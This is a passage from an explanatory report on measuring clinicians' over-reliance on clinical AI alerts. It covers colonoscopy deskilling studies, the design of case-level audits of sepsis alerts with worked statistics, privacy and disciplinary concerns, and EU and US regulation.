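The Stanford alert could still have worked under this model. If alerts there mainly lowered later scores, the true benefit was probably larger than 10.4 points, as Gallo and colleagues also argued. If alerts instead raise later scores, the estimate can exaggerate the benefit, but only slightly in Hait's example of a modest rise, where a true four-point benefit appears as 4.4 points.

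The checks in the Stanford study can't show which of these happened. Gallo and colleagues found no bunching, but a test on a limited number of patients can miss it. They also found little delay between patients' first score of 65 or more and their highest score. This would be expected if the alert had no effect on later scores, but also if it lowered them, because the first high score would then remain the highest. Analyzing the scores that nobody saw doesn't help either, because a hidden alert can't affect later scores.

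Hait also suggests comparing patients by a score from before any alert, such as their first. In the model, everyone whose first score is just above the threshold of 0 has an alert, and so do half of those just below it, because their second score crosses it. The two groups differ by two percentage points in risk and 50 percentage points in the share who had an alert. Dividing the first difference by the second, $2/0.50$, gives the true four-point effect. This assumes that early and late alerts help equally, which is awkward for a system meant to give earlier warning. The method may also leave few patients to compare, since many who later deteriorate have a low score on admission.

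### Unaided skill after using AI

All of these comparisons need a baseline of decisions made without the alert, and months of using a system may change that baseline. Suppose endoscopists find a growth in 28% of patients before they have AI, in 30% while using it, and in 22% when they work without it a year later. An experiment that randomly hides the AI's output during that year may estimate a benefit of eight percentage points. The detection rate with AI is only two points higher than before the AI arrived, and the other six points make up for lost skill.

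The 28% and 22% are close to the findings of a Polish colonoscopy study that Budzyń and colleagues published in 2025. They looked only at colonoscopies performed without AI, at four centres that had introduced it to help find polyps. As Sánchez reports, 19 experienced endoscopists found adenomas, growths that can become cancer, in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%) in the three months before the AI arrived. In the three months after, the figure was 145 of 648 (22.4%), a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% interval 1.6 to 10.5). Relying on the software may have made the endoscopists search less widely. An eye-tracking study by Troya and colleagues found that endoscopists' eyes travelled a shorter distance when they used such a system.

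The Polish study was not randomized, and Sánchez lists a general trend, a different mix of patients and the time of year as other possible explanations for the fall in detection. *Artificial intelligence in advanced endoscopic imaging* counters that detection fell even though the patients and procedures in the later period should have favoured a rise. That makes a simple change in the mix of patients a less likely explanation, but it doesn't rule out unrecorded differences. Once the AI was in routine use, an endoscopist's reason for doing a particular colonoscopy without it may also have affected the chance of finding something.

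A Norwegian trial that began before the Polish study was published found no such decline. In Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, 13 endoscopists performed 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases: before they had AI, while they used it, and after it was removed. The outcome was the share of colonoscopies with at least one polyp of 5 mm or more.

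| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After removal | Odds ratio, after against before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% | 1.03 (0.79 to 1.34) |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% | 0.93 (0.76 to 1.12) |

The AI helped the inexperienced group while it was on, and neither group did significantly better or worse afterwards than before. But for the experienced endoscopists, the group comparable with the Polish one, the interval includes a fall from 28% to about 23%. The Polish odds ratio was 0.69, with an interval from 0.53 to 0.89, so both studies are consistent with a moderate loss.

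Ordinary learning could be hiding a loss of skill among the inexperienced endoscopists. On average, they performed their last-phase colonoscopies about 17 months after their first-phase ones, and they would probably have improved over that time without AI. Pedersen and colleagues raise the same objection to a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, which also found no decline in unaided detection. The outcome measured in Norway was also different, because it excluded polyps under 5 mm and relied on the endoscopists' own estimates of size.

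Pedersen and colleagues also classify individual endoscopists, counting six of the 13 as having lost skill and five as having gained it. Most of these changes could be due to chance. Among the experienced endoscopists, the largest fall was from 36.1% to 28.5% and the largest rise was from 14.3% to 27.7%, and neither is statistically significant on its own. One of the inexperienced endoscopists performed only 14 colonoscopies in the last phase.

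The studies also measured different things. The Polish endoscopists were still using AI for other patients, while the Norwegians had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may disappear once the AI is gone. That would be reassuring for a hospital that gives up its system, but less so for one whose system fails for an afternoon, because its staff have been using it every day.

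Neither study had a group of endoscopists who worked without AI throughout the same months. A trial could randomize endoscopists to continue without AI, to use it throughout, or to use it and then stop. At the end, all of them would perform some colonoscopies without it. Comparing the first two groups would show whether endoscopists lose skill while they are using AI, and comparing the first and third would show whether any loss lasts after they stop.

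## Designing a case-level audit and its report

First judgements, hidden alerts and chart reviews each give a hospital part of what it needs to know about its alerts. A case-level audit puts them in one table, which an analyst can use to calculate any of the usual measures. The hospital should design the table before the alert goes live, because nobody can recover a clinician's first judgement afterwards, and the software may not keep scores below the threshold.

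### One row per patient and decision point

A decision point is a moment when a clinician could reasonably have acted on the patient's risk. For a flagged patient, the first alert is a natural choice. A patient with no alert has nothing to mark that moment, so the auditor has to pick one, such as a randomly chosen routine round of observations. Picking the last round before the patient became seriously ill would be unfair to the staff, who couldn't have known it was the last.

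These are the main fields, filled in for three invented patients at a hospital that hides half its sepsis alerts at random:

| Field | Patient 1 | Patient 2 | Patient 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision point | First alert | First alert | Random observation round |
| Score (threshold) | 0.71 (0.60) | 0.66 (0.60) | 0.52 (0.60) |
| Model version | 3.2 | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| Alert | Shown | Hidden | None |
| Earlier orders | None | Blood cultures | None |
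| Unaided judgement | No antibiotics | Not asked | Not asked |
| Final action | Antibiotics after 35 minutes | Antibiotics after 50 minutes | No antibiotics within 6 hours |
| Clinician code (years qualified) | C07 (3) | C12 (11) | C07 (3) |
| Adjudicated outcome | No sepsis | Sepsis | Sepsis |
| Chance of selection for audit | 15% | 15% | 20% |

Only the first row shows a change of mind. C07 wasn't going to treat the patient but did after seeing the alert, and the patient turned out not to have sepsis. In the second row, antibiotics followed an alert that nobody saw, so an analyst who didn't know the alert was hidden might think it prompted the treatment. In the third, the software and C07 both missed a case of sepsis, but the row can't show whether the lack of an alert reassured C07.

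The alert field should record whether a clinician saw the alert, the alert fired but nobody opened it, the software silenced it, or the patient's score was too low to trigger one. The unaided-judgement field should separate clinicians who were not asked from those who declined to answer. If the hospital hides a different share of alerts at night than during the day, the table should also record each alert's chance of being hidden. The action field should contain the drug, dose, tests and times, because "accepted" could mean anything from full treatment to one blood test. Saving the model's inputs lets the hospital run a later version of the model on the same patients.

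At least two reviewers should decide whether the patient had sepsis without seeing the score or the alert. They could first read the chart only up to the decision point and record what they would have done, then read the rest before deciding on the diagnosis. The hospital can then judge the clinician's decision against both the information available at the time and the patient's eventual diagnosis.

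### Which patients to review

Reviewing charts is slow, so most hospitals will have to sample. Consider again the 10,000 patients among whom an alert caught 400 cases of sepsis and missed 100. A simple random sample of 600 charts would contain only about six of the missed cases. Sampling equal numbers from three groups would find about 11. The hospital would not know the true number of sepsis cases in each group, but the table includes it to show how well the sample does:

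| Patients | Number | With sepsis | Charts reviewed | Sepsis found | Patients per chart |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alert fired | 1,350 | 400 | 200 | 59 | 6.75 |
| No alert, score near threshold | 1,000 | 50 | 200 | 10 | 5 |
| No alert, lower score | 7,650 | 50 | 200 | 1 | 38.25 |

The reviewers find sepsis in 70 of 600 charts, or 12%, although only 5% of all patients have it. To correct for this, they weight each case by the number of patients its chart represents, which gives an estimate of about 490 cases, close to the true 500.

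The last row is the weak point because each chart in it stands for 38 patients. Finding one case in 200 charts is compatible with about 7 to 210 cases among the 7,650 patients. The hospital could improve on this by reviewing every patient who had no alert but later had a positive blood culture, an unplanned move to intensive care or a death in hospital, and a random sample of the rest. The random sample is needed because reviewing only patients with these later events would miss those who recovered from sepsis that nobody noticed.

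The audit should also sample first judgements, since few nurses would tolerate a question before every alert. The software could choose one flagged patient in ten at random and ask "Would you start antibiotics now?" before it displays the alert. It should also ask at some observation rounds when no alert is due, or the question would reveal that one is coming. Random selection also lets the hospital measure how the question affects treatment. If clinicians treat 50% of flagged patients when the software asks first and 58% when it doesn't, asking has reduced treatment by about eight percentage points, and the hospital can allow for this when it interprets the switch fraction.

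### Which breakdowns to publish

The audit report should break down cases first by whether the alert fired and whether the patient had the condition, then by score band. A physician who treats nearly every patient with a score of 0.95 and few with 0.61 may be using the score sensibly, but her overall compliance rate would be the same if she treated the same share of patients at random.

Case difficulty needs to be measured independently, for example by the share of a separate panel who reach the right answer from the chart without advice. Using the audited clinicians' own first judgements would bring back the regression to the mean that complicated the mammography results. Experience is easy to record, but its effect is hard to estimate from a few clinicians. If an audit includes three senior consultants, its sample of senior consultants is still three, however many cases they review.

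Breaking results down by patient group can reveal harm even when clinicians respond to alerts the same way for everyone. Suppose they follow 60% of false alerts whatever the patient's first language, but the alert's PPV is 30% for patients who speak the hospital's main language and 15% for the others. Of every 100 alerts, 70 are false in the first group and 85 in the second, so clinicians give 42 needless treatments in the first group and 51 in the second. The overreliance rate doesn't show this difference, so the hospital should also report needless treatments per 100 alerts.

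Every percentage should appear with the counts behind it, so that readers can calculate whichever measure they prefer.

### How little twenty cases show

Clinician X, in the earlier comparison of three clinicians, held firm in 15 of the 20 cases where the first judgement was right and the advice wrong, so X's RSR is 0.75. The Wilson interval gives the range of true rates that are reasonably compatible with such a result. For an observed proportion $\hat p$ in $n$ cases, with $z = 1.96$ for 95% confidence, it is

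$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

For X, the Wilson interval is 0.53 to 0.89. That is narrow enough to distinguish X from Y, who held firm in 5 of 20 cases (0.11 to 0.47), but not from a colleague whose true rate is 60% or 85%. The Wilson interval also gives sensible results at the extremes. For someone who held firm all 20 times, it runs from 0.84 to 1, whereas the simplest textbook formula would give an interval of zero width.

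Estimating X's rate to within five percentage points would take about 290 such cases. Only 20 of X's 200 decisions were such cases, so the audit would need about 2,900 decisions from X alone, each with a recorded first judgement.

The formula assumes that cases are independent, but repeated alerts for the same patient are not. If each patient contributes five rows and the correlation between rows from the same patient is 0.5, then 600 rows carry about as much information as 200 independent ones.

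Breaking the results down further leaves very few rows in each subgroup. Two categories of advice, three levels of difficulty, four score bands, three levels of experience and five patient groups make 360 combinations, so an audit of 2,000 rows would average fewer than six per combination.

A multilevel model reduces this problem by letting clinicians' results inform one another. For the probability $p_{ij}$ that clinician $j$ holds firm in case $i$, a simple version is

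$$\ln\frac{p_{ij}}{1-p_{ij}} = \alpha + \beta x_i + u_j \qquad u_j \sim N(0, \tau^2)$$

Here $x_i$ is the difficulty of the case and $u_j$ is how far the clinician differs from the average. The model estimates $\tau$, the spread between clinicians, from all clinicians' data. It also pulls each clinician's estimate towards the average, more strongly for those with few cases.

Suppose the department's average is 75% and, given the spread between clinicians, carries the same weight as 20 cases. A clinician who held firm in 2 of 4 cases then gets an estimate of $(2+15)/(4+20)$, or 71%. One who held firm in 30 of 60 gets $(30+15)/(60+20)$, or 56%. Both have a raw rate of 50%, but there is much more evidence that the second clinician is really below average. However, pooling can make a real problem look milder. Y's 25% becomes 50%, so the report should show the raw counts next to the pooled estimates.

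Even after pooling, searching through subgroups until one looks alarming risks a false alarm. With 20 independent comparisons and no real differences, the chance that at least one will be significant at the 5% level is 64%. The apparent harm to the best mammogram readers came partly from cutoffs the researchers chose after seeing the results. A hospital should name a few breakdowns before looking at the data, state how many others it tried, and check any unexpected result against the following year's cases.

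### Publishing the rows without exposing people

In *Rethink reporting of evaluation results in AI*, Burnell and colleagues (2023) argued that aggregate scores hide where a system fails, and that other researchers can't find out if the detailed results are withheld. They called for results to be broken down by features of the problem and released for each test instance. They were writing about AI evaluations in general, but the mammography research illustrates their point. Alberdi and Povyakalo could look for opposite effects on different readers only because the original trial had kept every reader's decision on every film.

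The rows of a hospital audit describe patients and employees, so a hospital can't simply post them online. American privacy law allows two methods for removing identifying details. One requires the hospital to delete 18 kinds of identifier, including every date more precise than a year. An audit can still keep the order and spacing of events by recording minutes from the decision point instead of clock times. Even then, anyone who read about a young transplant patient's death in the local newspaper might recognize that patient's row.

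Clinicians are easier to identify than patients because there are fewer of them and their colleagues know their shifts. Even summary tables can reveal how an individual performed. Suppose a department reports that its seven consultants held firm in 40 of 60 cases, and that the six men among them held firm in 38 of 50. Anyone can subtract to find that the only woman held firm in 2 of 10.

Suppressing small cells makes it harder to identify people, but it can also hide overreliance, which is often found in those cells. A reasonable compromise is to publish only the breakdowns that can't expose anyone and let outside researchers analyse the case-level rows on a secure system, under an agreement not to identify people. A separate office should hold the key that links codes to names.

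### Using the audit to discipline clinicians

If managers used that key to find the clinicians who follow bad advice most often, much of the difference they saw would be due to chance, because each clinician would have only 20 relevant cases. If 40 clinicians all had a true RSR of 75%, about four would score 60% or lower and about four would score 90% or higher. Differences in patients and support would widen the spread, since a physician who works nights sees different cases and has less help.

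Discipline would also change what the audit measures. A nurse has a reason to accept every alert if she expects to be disciplined for overriding one when the patient turns out to have sepsis. A physician who knows that managers compare his first judgement with his final one can withhold the first or keep it vague. Both reactions would make the data less useful, and the nurse's patients might also get treatment they don't need.

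A hospital still can't ignore evidence that a clinician is dangerous. It could agree with staff beforehand that clinicians will see their own results privately, that managers will see only group results, and that the audit team will reveal a name only if a case suggests a serious risk to patients. An ordinary incident review can then examine the full chart, which is a fairer basis for a decision than a ratio. In the United States, a 2005 law protects some analyses that hospitals prepare for patient safety organizations from use in court, but it doesn't protect the underlying medical records.

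In the European Union, automating staff evaluation would bring further obligations. Mondaq's *The AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) lists AI systems for employee monitoring and performance evaluation as high-risk under the AI Act. The rules for these systems apply from 2 December 2027.

### What standards and laws ask for

Existing standards include some of these fields, but none of the main ones requires a full case-level audit. DECIDE-AI, a guideline that Vasey and colleagues published in 2022 for reporting early clinical studies of AI decision support, comes closest. Researchers who follow it report how far users agreed with the system, when and why they departed from its recommendations and, where applicable, whether the recommendations changed their minds. The guideline is voluntary and applies to published studies, not routine monitoring.

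The Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), an American group that develops guidance on medical AI, recommends measures in its *Testing and Evaluation (T&E) Framework* that include detection accuracy, task completion time and accuracy in different groups of patients. None of the measures compares clinicians' decisions with and without advice. The closest is "safety-related overrides", the number or share of outputs that clinicians reject or modify because the output might cause harm.

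That measure counts only the unsafe recommendations that clinicians catch. Suppose a system makes 100 unsafe recommendations a month, and clinicians at first reject 60 of them. A year later they have grown used to the system and reject only 30. Safety-related overrides have halved, which looks like an improvement, but the number of unsafe recommendations that clinicians follow has risen from 40 to 70. CHAI advises hospitals to track the measure over time, but they can't interpret the trend without an independent count of unsafe recommendations.

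The EU's AI Act is the only one of these that mentions automation bias in law. Article 14 requires the makers of high-risk systems to design them so that the people overseeing them can stay aware of this bias and can disregard or override the output. Article 12 requires such systems to log events automatically, and Article 26 requires the organizations using them to keep the logs under their control for at least six months. None of these articles requires anyone to measure how often over-reliance happens. A hospital that waits a year before reviewing outcomes should copy the logs within the first six months, in case the software deletes them after that.

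These duties don't yet apply because the Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments that entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed them. According to Mondaq's *Life Sciences Outlook 2026* (2026), they will apply from 2 August 2028 to AI in medical devices that need an independent conformity assessment, a year later than planned. The amendments also limit some requirements where medical device law already gives equal or better protection, and the European Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify which requirements these are. Systems for emergency patient triage fall under a different part of the Act, which applies from 2 December 2027.

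Many existing alerts may remain outside the rules for longer. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), a high-risk system already on the market when the rules begin to apply is covered only if its design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities are an exception.

The United States has a more specific rule about clinicians' responses, but it leaves out most risk scores. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) sets the criteria for certifying health record software. Certification is voluntary for developers, but hospitals need certified software to avoid cuts to their Medicare payments. ONC's *Decision support interventions* (2024) requires certified software to let users give feedback on "evidence-based" decision support and to make it available for export. Each entry must include at least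 the intervention, action taken, any feedback, user, date and location.

This minimum leaves out the patient, so a hospital whose software exports only these fields can't link a response to an outcome. It also leaves out the score, the clinician's unaided judgement and any record of patients without an alert. The requirement covers only "evidence-based" tools, which excludes any tool that learned its rules from training data (ONC calls these "predictive"). It therefore applies to an alert that fires whenever temperature and heart rate pass fixed limits, but not to a machine-learning sepsis score such as COMPOSER. Drummond Group's *Unveiling Progress* notes that ONC originally proposed the feedback requirement for both kinds of tool, then limited it to evidence-based ones in the final rule.

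ONC has since cut the requirements for predictive tools further. According to National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification* (2026), the HTI-5 rule, published on 28 October 2026 and effective from 28 December, keeps the feedback requirement for evidence-based tools. But developers of predictive tools will no longer have to manage specified risks or give users standard information about how they built and tested the tools, including any available results on accuracy in local data and effects on patients. Hospitals and clinicians objected that the change leaves them to vet AI themselves, according to Legal 500's *HTI-5 Promotes Deregulatory Certification Actions, Leaves Information Blocking Rules Untouched* (2026), and ONC has said it may return to AI oversight in a later rule.

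The proposed rule would have made audits even harder. ONC's *HTI-5 Proposed Rule Chart* shows that the agency planned to remove the criteria for audit logs, which record who did what in a patient's record. The final rule keeps these criteria, but hospitals will have to rely on their contracts with suppliers for everything else. A hospital that wants to run this kind of audit should ask its supplier for every score (including those below the threshold), the model version, a record of what appeared on screen and the ability to hide alerts at random.

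### The objection to measuring reliance at all

Sivaraman, Morrison and colleagues (2025) argue in *Over-Relying on Reliance* that researchers judge clinical AI too narrowly. They call the usual measures (trust, reliance, acceptance and performance) "TRAP", and object that these assume a clinician either accepts or rejects the AI's answer to a preset question. In practice, clinicians often follow only part of a recommendation, and they may see it at a different point in their work than they would in an experiment. For example, an alert that persuaded physicians in testing is useless if it appears after they have entered the order.

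Their other two objections concern what counts as a benefit. A wrong diagnosis may still prompt a test or an early follow-up appointment that helps the patient. Clinicians also find uses that nobody planned, such as showing an AI's explanation to a patient or using it to justify a decision to a colleague. Suppose a sepsis score never changes who gets antibiotics, but nurses use it to decide which patients to discuss first at handover. An audit that recorded only antibiotic decisions would find no reliance, and the hospital might switch off a tool that its staff value.

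The first three objections are mainly arguments for better audits. The counterfactual definition of reliance also covers partial and indirect influence, provided the table records doses, tests and timing. Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues did something similar in their sepsis treatment experiment, where they measured how often physicians chose a plan close to the recommended one. Auditing real shifts shows the role the alert plays in practice, and recording follow-up tests and outcomes lets auditors count any good that wrong advice does.

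The last objection is harder to answer, because an auditor can't include a column for a use that nobody has thought of. Watching and interviewing clinicians can reveal such uses, which the hospital can then add to the table. Sivaraman and colleagues recommend this kind of open-ended research, but they don't want evaluators to abandon measures of trust and reliance entirely. Unexpected benefits don't remove the need to look for harm, because a score that improves handovers can also lead a nurse to overlook a patient with no alert.

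Their criticism is most persuasive when reliance is used as a target, because a department could raise its switch fraction or RSR without making better decisions.
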